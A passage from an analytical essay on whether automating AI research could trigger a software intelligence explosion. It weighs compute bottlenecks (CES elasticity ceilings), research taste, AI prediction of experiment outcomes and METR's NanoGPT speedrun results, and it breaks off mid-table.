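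Erdil's colleague Tamay Besiroglu added to this argument in an April 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that older kinds of software improved by roughly 30% a year, about as fast as hardware did, and that progress in AI sped up when growth in its compute did. He also said that new methods tend to come more often from laboratories with many chips than from universities. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a team at the University of Chicago and published by Epoch AI, also supports this view, reporting that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

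Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, was not convinced that compute caused the progress, since the whole industry was growing at the time. He also pointed out that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil replied that either of two complementary inputs can be the bottleneck. A badly run laboratory can waste the largest stock of chips, and a well-run one can be held back by having too few, just as an army of 100 people will not get very far however good its leaders are.

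Patel also cited a survey in which AI researchers guessed that with a thirtieth of their compute they would still make about a third of their usual progress. Erdil answered that one researcher with less compute still benefits from everyone else's discoveries. Nobody has seen how much progress the whole industry would make with a thirtieth of its compute.

This survey is also hard to reconcile with the Gemini researcher's guess. If labour and compute complement each other, losing compute should hurt proportionally more than gaining compute helps. Yet the guesses are that a 30-fold cut would slow work by a factor of three, while a tenfold increase would speed it up by a factor of five, which is a much stronger effect. The two guesses may concern different things, since one is about individuals and the other about a whole programme, but the mismatch shows that such answers are weak evidence.

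Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that their evidence is of low quality and call an explosion unlikely, not impossible. Erdil, by then at Google DeepMind, still held roughly this view in November 2026, when Patel hosted a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil said their main disagreement was over the software-only singularity, another name for a software intelligence explosion. Erdil described it as an improvement in algorithms of many orders of magnitude, perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil judged that "the evidence we have is not sufficient to give high credence to that" and put the chance at 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

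### A ceiling on the speed of progress

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If laboratories use 0.7% more research labour per unit of compute when compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, σ is 0.7. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, whereas above 1 a laboratory can make up for a shortage of one input with enough of the other.

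The constant-elasticity production function turns this into a formula. Let Y be the pace of algorithmic progress, E experiment compute and L research labour:

Y = [αE^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how much compute matters relative to labour. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, so it is negative when σ is below 1. If E and L both equal 1 today, Y also equals 1, which is today's pace.

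Now keep compute at 1 and let labour grow. With a negative ρ, the term L^ρ shrinks. At ρ = −0.5, for example, it is 0.1 when labour has grown 100-fold and 0.01 when labour has grown 10,000-fold. With unlimited labour it disappears, and only the compute term remains:

Y → α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights, α is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.5^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.5 this is 0.5^(−2), or 4, so no number of researchers, however clever, could make progress more than four times as fast as today. The table gives the ceiling for several values of ρ and the pace the formula predicts for 900 times the labour.

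| ρ | σ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −0.43 | 0.70 | 4.5 | 5 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 30 | none |

The interviewees' range of 2 to 20 covers most of the middle column, so their answers rule out very little. Even a precise answer about 900-fold labour would not settle where the ceiling is. Raising ρ from −0.1 to 0 less than doubles the predicted pace, but it removes a ceiling of about 1,000.

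A graph in Davidson's note for Forethought uses ρ = −0.2, which gives a ceiling of 32, rounded in the note to "about 30". Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, mainly because good researchers could get much more from each experiment. Davidson therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

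Erdil and Barnett used an estimate of 0.7 for σ from US manufacturing, where the two inputs are labour and capital. They wrote that this value would end an explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson could not tell how they got the tenfold figure. A ceiling of 5 limits the speed of progress, so efficiency could still improve more than tenfold at five times today's speed.

One possible explanation is that the feedback weakens early. In the formula with σ = 0.7 and equal weights, 1% more labour at first raises the pace by 0.5%. Once labour has grown tenfold, another 1% raises it by only 0.27%, and after a hundredfold increase, by 0.12%. Epoch AI had estimated that, with labour as the sole input, the feedback might be only just strong enough to sustain acceleration. If so, losing about half its strength over the first tenfold increase in labour would stop the acceleration.

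### Whether labour and compute are in balance today

All these ceilings assume a starting point where labour and compute matter equally. A commenter on Davidson's note showed how much this assumption matters with a thought experiment. Imagine a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who has the ability of a median employee but thinks at a tenth of the speed. Bob could set his own labour and compute to 1, take ρ = −0.5 and conclude that billions of superhuman researchers would speed up progress at most fourfold. Real companies already make progress far more than four times as fast as Bob could, so something in his calculation is wrong.

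The mistake is to treat Bob's world as balanced. Suppose real companies are balanced and employ 1,000 median researchers who think at normal speed. Bob then supplies 1/10,000 of their labour. With L = 0.0001 in the formula, his pace is about 1/2,550 of today's. Unlimited labour would raise that pace by a factor of about 10,000, while unlimited compute would raise it by only 2%, because Bob already has more chips than he can use.

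Davidson answered that companies' spending shows which inputs are scarce. AI companies pay their best researchers very high salaries, and those researchers ask for more compute, so neither input can be close to worthless, and the real world is not like Bob's. This seems right, but it supports only the claim that the two inputs are roughly balanced, and the ceiling is sensitive to their weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, and companies spent their money where it helped most, α would be about two thirds. The ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would then be 7.6 instead of 32. The Gemini researcher's guess would imply an α of about 0.75 and a ceiling of about 4.

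The commenter's second objection was that the simple formula with a strongly negative ρ doesn't fit the past decade. By the commenter's estimate, the compute available for AI experiments had varied by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and the amount of research labour by three or four. Suppose the two were in balance at the start and compute then grew 10,000 times more than labour. At ρ = −0.5, another 1% of compute would now add about 0.01% to the pace of progress. Companies would then have almost no reason to buy more chips for research, but they spend billions of dollars on them.

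People who think compute sets the pace can keep the formula if they replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. Suppose each such experiment takes 1% of the compute of a frontier training run. A laboratory with enough compute for ten frontier runs can then do 1,000 near-frontier experiments. If its total compute and the size of frontier runs both grow tenfold, it can still do only 1,000. Davidson guessed that this number had stayed level or fallen a little over ten years, while effective research labour had grown about tenfold. If labour and experiments had mattered equally at the start, and labour then grew tenfold relative to experiments, 1% more labour would add 0.28% to the pace with ρ = −0.4. It would therefore still make sense for laboratories to spend money on both, as they do.

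This argument is harder to dismiss than the one about compute in general, and it explains why laboratories want more chips every year. But it holds only if researchers need experiments close to frontier scale. If they can learn the same things from runs that use an ever smaller share of a laboratory's compute, they can run a growing number of useful experiments on the same chips.

### Waiting for results

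Even a laboratory with plenty of chips has to wait for its experiments to finish. Each step of a training run starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps have to happen in order. Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this serial depth. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but shortening each experiment takes technical advances such as faster chips.

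If each experiment takes 90 days, the low estimate for GPT-4.5's final run, and depends on the result of the one before, a laboratory can complete at most four a year, however many researchers it has. Most experiments are far shorter, and waiting a few hours for each result limits research much less.

The interviews suggest that the speed-up from AI copies depends heavily on how much of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments. If that share is w, and the copies think and code 30 times as fast while experiments take as long as before, the project takes w + (1 − w)/30 of its original time. Researcher 1's speed-up of 1.5 then requires w to be about 65%, while Researcher 4's tenfold speed-up requires about 7%. Either the two had very different projects in mind, or Researcher 4 expected the copies to shorten the experiments too.

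Extra researchers also have to find different things to do. A million automated researchers who have the same idea are no more useful than one. Trammell argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the means of dividing the work, coordinating it and combining the results. One of Forethought's interviewees similarly worried that additional researchers might mostly make work for each other, because they would have to review each other's code.

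Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of every experiment. Trammell expects this to bring a large but limited one-time gain. If coordination methods then improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, coordination causes no delay. If they improve more slowly, a technological explosion comes later, or progress settles at a higher but steady rate. Trammell still thinks automation will probably produce an explosion, and proposes measuring how much coordination limits progress by giving ever larger groups of AI agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed period.

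### Dividing chips between thinking and testing

In the interview scenario, the AI copies have their own chips, but a real laboratory has to divide its chips between automated researchers and their experiments.

The production function can show the best split in a simple case. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, no human researchers and equal weights on labour and experiments. It gives a fraction s of the chips to thinking and 1 − s to testing. Each chip used for thinking supplies a units of research labour, so a rises as the AI researchers get better or cheaper to run. The pace of progress is then:

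Y = [0.5(1 − s)^ρ + 0.5(as)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

At the best split, a chip adds as much in one use as in the other, so the laboratory gains nothing by moving one. Setting the two marginal gains equal gives:

(1 − s)^(ρ−1) = a^ρ × s^(ρ−1)

Solving this for the ratio of thinking to testing, and using ρ = 1 − 1/σ, gives a short rule:

s/(1 − s) = a^(σ−1)

When σ is 1, the ratio is always 1 and the laboratory splits its chips evenly, however good its AI researchers become. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so better AI researchers get a smaller share of the chips. A few chips then supply all the thinking that the experiments can use.

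| Labour per chip (a) | Share for thinking, σ = 2/3 | Pace, σ = 2/3 | Share for thinking, σ = 1 | Pace, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 8 | 33% | 2.4 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 6.0 | 50% | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 7.8 | 50% | 1,000 |

With σ = 2/3, the pace can never exceed 8 times its starting value. The earlier ceiling accounts for a factor of 4, and moving the half of the chips used for thinking to experiments accounts for the other factor of 2. If σ were above 1, a laboratory with very good AI researchers would do best to use most of its chips for thinking instead.

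The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding inference doesn't show which case is right. The share started very low because human researchers don't use compute to think, so it was bound to rise as AI took over their work. If the share later fell while the AI researchers kept improving, that would be better evidence that σ is below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues separate the uses of compute in a similar way, but they add the training of the final model. In their model, experiment compute and inference compute help produce better algorithms, which then combine with training compute and data to produce more capable models. A laboratory can therefore run short of chips in three ways. It may have too few for the experiments its AI researchers could run, too few to run the AI researchers themselves, or too few to train a model that makes full use of the better algorithms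 it finds.

To compare their model with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human labour, inference compute and experiment compute into a single measure of research effort, weighting each input's growth by its share of spending. For example, if experiments took half the research budget and their compute doubled while everything else stayed the same, research effort would rise by about 41%.

If the shares of spending never changed, this method would be equivalent to assuming σ = 1, which implies no ceiling. If σ is below 1, the share spent on experiments should rise as AI makes research labour cheaper. Company accounts could show whether this is happening, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on inference for research.

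## The view that better researchers need fewer experiments

The ceilings on research speed depend on the assumption that researchers will keep learning about as much from a unit of compute as they do now. Many people who expect a software intelligence explosion reject that assumption. They accept that experiments are necessary, but they think automated researchers will become much better than people at choosing experiments and learning from them.

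### Davidson's answers to the compute argument

In the note for Forethought, Davidson gives seven reasons to doubt the ceilings, two of which concern measurement. Economists find σ hard to estimate even for factories. Their data also usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Both points are correct, but they only make the estimates less reliable and don't show that σ is higher in AI research than in manufacturing.

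Davidson also points out that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods. Jones, the economist who modelled ideas as recipes, has suggested that firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers might do this in days or weeks, which seems too quick if they have to test the new methods in training runs. To show that thinking could in principle replace experiments entirely, Davidson imagines AI researchers so numerous that they do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. But AI researchers run on chips, so this would take far more compute than training the network.

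A stronger argument is that the economic estimates describe what happens when firms hire more workers, whereas AI researchers may also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would go if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Their median answer was a factor of six, which is more than the factor of 5 that the formula with σ = 0.7 allows for an unlimited number of researchers.

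Davidson also argues that better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on models of a given capability. If research needed near-frontier experiments, progress should have slowed over the past decade, because the number of those experiments did not grow. The lack of an apparent slowdown is some evidence that research does not need them, although growth in research labour may have hidden a slowdown.

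Davidson puts the most weight on the argument that AI can be improved in many ways. A laboratory might learn from small experiments, design better experiments, write better software around existing models, or use models to produce training data for their successors. A shortage of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion only if it limited all of these. The logic is sound, but a method that needs little compute may also yield only modest gains.

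The remaining reason, described above, is that the implied ceilings look too low. Overall, Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year. Davidson expects any bottleneck to matter mostly in the later stages. With 1,000 times today's labour, the formula's predicted pace with ρ = −0.2 is about a third of its predicted pace with ρ = 0, and with 100,000 times the labour it is only a sixteenth.

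### Getting more from each run

Preventing failed runs would probably save the least compute. Failed runs and debugging took less than 14% of the compute used to develop the speech model Moshi, so avoiding both entirely would have allowed at most 16% more experiments. Bugs that let a run finish with a wrong result may do more harm, since they can lead a laboratory to drop a good idea or build on a bad one, but these runs aren't counted as failed.

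Better experimental design can save more. Suppose a laboratory wants to measure the effects of three changes and has enough compute for eight runs. If it tests the changes one at a time, it needs four set-ups (the standard recipe and one for each change) and can run each twice. In a factorial design, it runs each of the eight possible on-off combinations once. Each change is on in four runs and off in four, so every run helps to measure every change. The one-at-a-time method would need 16 runs for the same precision. With seven changes, a similar design needs a quarter as many runs as testing one at a time, provided the changes don't affect one another. But statisticians have used such designs for decades, so good researchers may already get much of this gain.

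Researchers can also stop unpromising runs early. Suppose the laboratory with 500 tests a year stops 80% of its runs after a tenth of their planned length. Each candidate then takes 0.28 of a full run on average, so the laboratory can try about 1,790 candidates a year. If it never stops a good one, it finds 36 new techniques instead of 10. If it stops half of the good ones, it still finds 18. Early stopping increases the number of techniques found as long as more than 28% of the good candidates survive, compared with the 20% that would survive if runs were stopped at random.

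But the benefits of some methods appear late in training. Muon-SW, for example, weakens weight decay as the step size shrinks towards the end, so a test that stopped after a tenth of the run would probably miss most of its effect.

Finally, each run can use less compute. Because of improvements made in the NanoGPT speedrun, a researcher who tests ideas at its target loss can now run about 19 times as many tests on the same chips. Davidson notes that a washing-machine factory could never gain as much by improving every step of its process, which is one reason to distrust estimates of σ from manufacturing. Testing ideas on much smaller models could reduce the compute further, if the results hold for large ones.

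These savings multiply, so preventing failures (a factor of 1.16), using the three-change factorial design (2) and stopping runs early, assuming this loses half the good candidates (1.8), would together make the same compute about four times as effective. Real laboratories already do some of this, so they have less to gain.

### Testing the best candidates first

Choosing better experiments could save more than any of these, because a laboratory that knows which ideas will fail doesn't have to test them. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, who modelled AI as a predictor of useful combinations, have developed this into a theory of prioritised search. As Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) summarise it in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, an AI model ranks candidate molecules, materials or designs, and researchers run costly tests on the ones with the highest expected returns.

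Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 candidate ideas, of which 100 are real improvements, and can test 500. Without a predictor, it finds 10 on average. With a predictor that scores every idea, it can test the 500 with the highest scores. One measure of the predictor's accuracy is how often it scores a good idea above a useless one. If the scores of good and useless ideas follow bell curves of equal width, this accuracy determines what share of the tested ideas are real improvements.

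| Accuracy on pairs | Real improvements found in 500 tests | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10 | 1 in 50 |
| 60% | 18 | 1 in 28 |
| 64% | 22 | 1 in 23 |
| 77% | 39 | 1 in 13 |
| 90% | 68 | 1 in 7 |

A predictor that is right on only 64% of pairs still more than doubles the number of discoveries.

A predictor also makes it useful to have more ideas than the laboratory can test. In Weitzman's model, extra candidates eventually stop mattering because the laboratory can't test them all. Suppose AI systems write 50,000 candidates of the same average quality, and the predictor is 77% accurate. The 500 it ranks highest would contain about 89 real improvements instead of 39. Cheap research labour therefore increases discoveries even though the number of tests stays the same.

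This calculation overstates the predictor's usefulness. It assumes that the scores remain reliable at the top of the list, where many of the ideas are probably ones the predictor has scored too highly. It also leaves out what happens after the first year. At 77% accuracy, only 61 of the 4,500 remaining ideas are good, or one in 74, so the laboratory needs new candidates or a better predictor.

Evidence from other fields suggests that a predictor may also direct a laboratory towards ideas that resemble earlier successes, because it works best where it has plenty of data. Bazzichi and colleagues cite research on drug discovery in which AI helped most with moderately novel drugs, and in firms that knew the field well enough to spot false positives. They also cite a study of scientific papers in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while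 the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%.

### How well AI can predict experimental results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can tell which of two research ideas will work better. They collected pairs of competing methods from papers at major AI conferences, with descriptions that left out the results. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper's experiments, so that differences in set-up wouldn't distort the comparison. Each pair had results on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on most of them.

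Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a search tool for older papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea had appeared after GPT-4.1's June 2024 knowledge cutoff. The trained model picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without the extra training. They showed each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. GPT-4.1 therefore probably had some relevant knowledge about the ideas even without the extra training.

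For the human comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing predicted the results of 45 pairs. Five people judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the AI system was right on 29 (64.4%). When Wen and colleagues counted only the best-performing expert on each topic, the humans got 27 right. The system did no worse than the experts, but 45 pairs are too few to show how much better it is.

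Published papers contain few ideas that failed outright, so the most relevant test is the one on unpublished ideas, which used 33 comparisons between these ideas and standard methods. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system was right on 21 of the 33 comparisons, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the skill carries over to new ideas.

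*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) later showed that a small model can learn to make such predictions, but the model's skill did not carry over to the other fields tested. The model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 10,600 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. It scored 77.1% on other pairs from the same leaderboards, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training. It did better when one idea was far ahead of the other (about 85%) than when the two were close (71%), which is useful to a laboratory looking for large improvements. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored only 46%, about as well as GPT-5.

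AI models do worse when they have to judge whether research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Longer reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but most other models didn't benefit as clearly. Since nobody carried out the proposals, the researchers' preferences may be wrong. Before they discussed the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time.

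Anthropic has also compared its models with its own researchers at choosing the next step in real research sessions. A judge model rated the AI's choice better than the human's in 51% of cases for a model from November 2025, and in 64% for one from April 2026. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, the test used moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, so the figures show that the models are improving, but not that their judgement is better than the researchers' overall.

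### Research taste in the AI Futures Project's model

Research taste means skill in choosing experiments and learning from them, which one can measure as progress per experiment. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, gives taste a central part in an intelligence explosion. Its main equation is:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

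Experiment throughput combines coding labour and experiment compute in a constant-elasticity formula, with ρ at about −0.16, so better coding helps less and less as compute runs short. Research taste is a separate factor that multiplies throughput. If taste doubles, the same experiments produce twice as much progress, so better taste can still increase progress after throughput reaches its limit.

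The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and a 99.9th-percentile researcher's at 3.7, so each standard deviation of human ability multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI systems gain a fixed number of standard deviations each time their effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) doubles. Better algorithms therefore produce AI systems with better research taste, which then find still better algorithms.

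Whether this loop speeds up depends on two numbers. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency S multiplies AI taste by 2^m, but also makes further ideas harder to find, so that the same growth rate then needs 2^β times as much research effort. With compute and throughput fixed, the growth rate of S is proportional to:

S^(m − β)

If m is larger than β, progress accelerates through better taste alone, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If m exceeds β by 0.2, each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take less than four years in total, though physical limits would stop them first. If m is smaller than β by 0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the eleventh takes two years.

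With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, a taste-only singularity occurs in 38% of simulations. This result depends heavily on extrapolating beyond the human range, where nobody knows whether better taste keeps multiplying progress at the same rate. If it does, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would make about 50 times as much progress per experiment as the median researcher. The model sets an upper limit on taste, and its makers acknowledge that many of its parameters are intuitive guesses.

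The model also leaves out the possibility that a laboratory with abundant research labour could speed up progress by moving to research that needs less compute. Partly for this reason, Lifland put the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding at 30%, above the model's 26%.

Large gains may not require superhuman taste. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. In most of its simulations, research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 without superhuman taste. But compute also keeps growing in these simulations, so they don't show what AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips.

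### Where checking costs little

Researchers can also avoid the bottleneck by working on problems with tests that take little compute. AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is used on such problems. A person supplies a program and a way to score it automatically. Language models then propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve made one piece of code used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%.

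Testing such code takes little compute because the system only has to confirm that the output is correct and measure how long the code takes to run. The same applies to much of the software that moves data and schedules work on chips. Automated researchers can improve all of this with few training runs, and the compute they save can be used for more experiments. But faster code can only bring a laboratory's chips closer to their theoretical speed. If a training run uses 40% of that speed, perfect code could make it at most 2.5 times as fast. Further gains have to come from methods that need less computation or produce better models, and testing those methods requires training runs.

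Mathematics is a more dramatic example, because AI systems solved many open problems in 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cites AI's progress in verifiable domains as one reason for expecting superintelligence sooner. Earlier in the year, Patel thought it was probably at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

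The comparison with mathematics is strongest for the thinking part of research. If AI can find a long proof that mathematicians missed, it can probably also find training methods that AI researchers missed, and notice flaws in an experiment before anyone runs it. It therefore seems unlikely that automated researchers' ideas will be only slightly better than people's.

AI algorithms are tested differently from theorems. A theorem's truth follows from its axioms, so a mathematician can settle it by thinking, and a computer can check a formal proof with very little compute. Nobody can determine the value of a new optimiser by reasoning alone. A gain in a small model may also disappear in a large one, whereas a proof stays valid whatever anyone later builds on it. Experiments are noisy too, so even a correct idea can fail a test.

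Cheap checking also helps AI systems learn. A model can attempt millions of mathematical problems in training and have each attempt checked reliably. If testing a training method took one GPU-day at $2 an hour, a million tests would cost about $50 million. A test at the scale of the NanoGPT speedrun costs about 60 cents, so a million would cost about $600,000. In cost of checking, training methods that researchers can judge at that scale are therefore much closer to mathematics than methods that work only in large models.

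### Smarter researchers and more of them

Some models of an intelligence explosion assume that enough mediocre researchers can match one brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

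Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Greater efficiency is like having more AI researchers. The tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. If AI can do half the tasks, an unlimited supply of AI labour raises research output at most sixfold. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold.

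Greater capability isn't enough for an explosion either. If a laboratory's chips supply only ten times as much labour as its human staff, research output can't rise more than elevenfold, even if AI can do nearly every task. An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Tadepalli estimates how many times capability and efficiency each double when total research effort doubles. The test requires both figures to exceed 1. The estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, each with a wide margin of error. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Smarter AI researchers would therefore probably not be enough unless laboratories could also run many of them cheaply.

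Tadepalli deliberately leaves experiment compute out of the model, so the 49% figure isn't evidence about whether better researchers would overcome a shortage of experiments. Adding experiments as another scarce input would probably lower the figure.

### Whether taste can improve without more experiments

The main objection to this view is that researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out. *You can't skip exploration* names three factors that determine research output: the number of experiments, how much general insight researchers draw from each, and how well they choose them. If people learn to choose well from past experiments, a compute shortage reduces both the number of experiments and researchers' skill in choosing them. The AI Futures Model doesn't include this link, because it treats AI taste as a function of effective compute.

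Taste may also go out of date as methods change, so if taste speeds up progress, it may also become obsolete sooner. If a laboratory gains 100 units of useful experience a year from its experiments, and a quarter of its stock becomes obsolete each year, the stock levels off at 400 units. If methods start changing four times as fast while the number of experiments stays the same, about 68% becomes obsolete each year and the stock falls to about 146 units.

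The prediction studies give this objection some support. GPT-4.1 improved because it trained on thousands of past results. When Wen and colleagues trained it on its own written reasoning instead, it did no better than before. They also trained GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model whose knowledge ended in 2021, on the same results, and it scored only 53.7%. They suspect weaker reasoning and outdated knowledge both held it back. The 8-billion-parameter model's poor results outside language tasks also suggest that taste doesn't carry over easily to unfamiliar problems.

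One reply is that AI systems can learn from experiments that other people have already run. The system trained on 6,000 pairs from published papers could still predict results for ideas that appeared after its knowledge cutoff. A laboratory can also train on the records of all its own runs, including unpublished failures, which is more than any human researcher could read. But once the models have learned from the existing records, they can gain new experience only as fast as the laboratory runs new experiments.

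After that, AI researchers would have to learn more from each result. This seems possible, since people develop research judgement from far fewer examples than these models used. But the human experts in Wen and colleagues' test did no better than chance, so people may be a poor guide to how much judgement anyone can learn from a few experiments.

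## The view that good ideas remain scarce

Both views so far assume that a laboratory has more ideas worth testing than it can test. On a third view, combinations of known techniques are plentiful, but good ones are rare and hard to think of. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), for example, describes automated research as limited by language models' ability to come up with effective ideas. If so, a laboratory that bought more chips would mostly use them to test bad ideas.

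Whether an idea is worth testing depends on the price of the test. If an idea has a chance p of working, a success is worth V and the test costs c, the test pays for itself only if:

p × V > c

Suppose an improvement is worth $100,000 to a laboratory. A run of one GPU-month costs about $1,500, so it is worth doing only if the idea has a better than 1.5% chance of working. If a 60-cent run could test the idea, a chance of one in 160,000 would be enough. A laboratory can therefore have millions of untested combinations and still have none that justifies a large run.

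### Raising the budget to see what is scarce

Increasing the testing budget can show whether tests or ideas are scarcer. If results keep improving, the number of tests was the limit, but if they stop improving before the budget runs out, the limit was the supply of ideas.

Suppose an agent can think of 40 ideas, four of them work, and each test costs $100. With a budget of $2,000, the agent finds two improvements on average. With $4,000, it can test every idea and find all four. A budget of $10,000 gives the same result, because the agent has nothing to spend the remaining $6,000 on. More money for tests therefore helps the agent only up to $4,000, and beyond that it needs more ideas.

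Real results are harder to interpret. Gains normally slow as a search goes on because each new result has to beat the best one so far. A slowdown alone therefore doesn't show that ideas have run out. Random variation between runs can also look like progress.

Agents may also leave part of their budget unspent because their work is poorly organised. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that build models for tabular data. These agents repeatedly fixed the same bugs and often failed to tune settings even with much of the compute budget left. Better prompts, better search methods and a shared record of known bugs recovered some of the waste.

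A model that does best with few tests may not do best with many. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to work out a judge's hidden preferences from a limited number of scores. Anthropic's Fable 5 beat every other model at the smaller budgets but didn't improve at the largest, where it did about as well as the older Opus 4.6. This task isn't algorithm discovery, but it shows why a result at one budget is weak evidence of the result at the next.

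### Six models on the NanoGPT speedrun

In July 2026, METR published results from a test close to this one on the NanoGPT speedrun. It was designed to measure an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. If people need $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and an agent gains 1% from its first $500 and nothing after that, the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500. Below that budget, the agent achieves more than people would with the same money, and above it, less.

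To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two contributors who together held 25 of the 82 records, and asked an AI model to judge how much work had gone into each record. Both methods gave very roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

The six models started from a record training time of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. Each had up to $10,000 to spend over five days and the use of 32 H100 chips. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Afterwards, METR repeated the agents' timings to separate real gains from those due to chance.

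GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, the two oldest models, had nothing left after this check. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and rejected the rest mainly because they were too closely fitted to the exact target.

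By the budget test, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were short of ideas almost from the start. The result is less clear for the newer models, which kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of spending brought only about the same small gain. If Opus 4.8's 1.5% gain had come evenly over the six doublings from about $150 to $10,000, each doubling would have added 0.25%. The next doubling would cost another $10,000, and people could be expected to find a 4% gain for that amount.

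The agents produced many combinations. GPT-5.5, for example, produced about 650 variants, but most only changed the values of the same few settings. METR compares this to picking apples, where an agent takes the ones it can reach and a second run of the same agent reaches the same ones. That would explain why agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

The human contributors also described a shortage of ideas. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, mostly using one chip at a time, and one said the bottleneck had been ideas, not compute. They spent most of their hours on ideas that failed. One contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and the only one that worked cut the training time by 3.1%.

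The dollar figures are uncertain, because they depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
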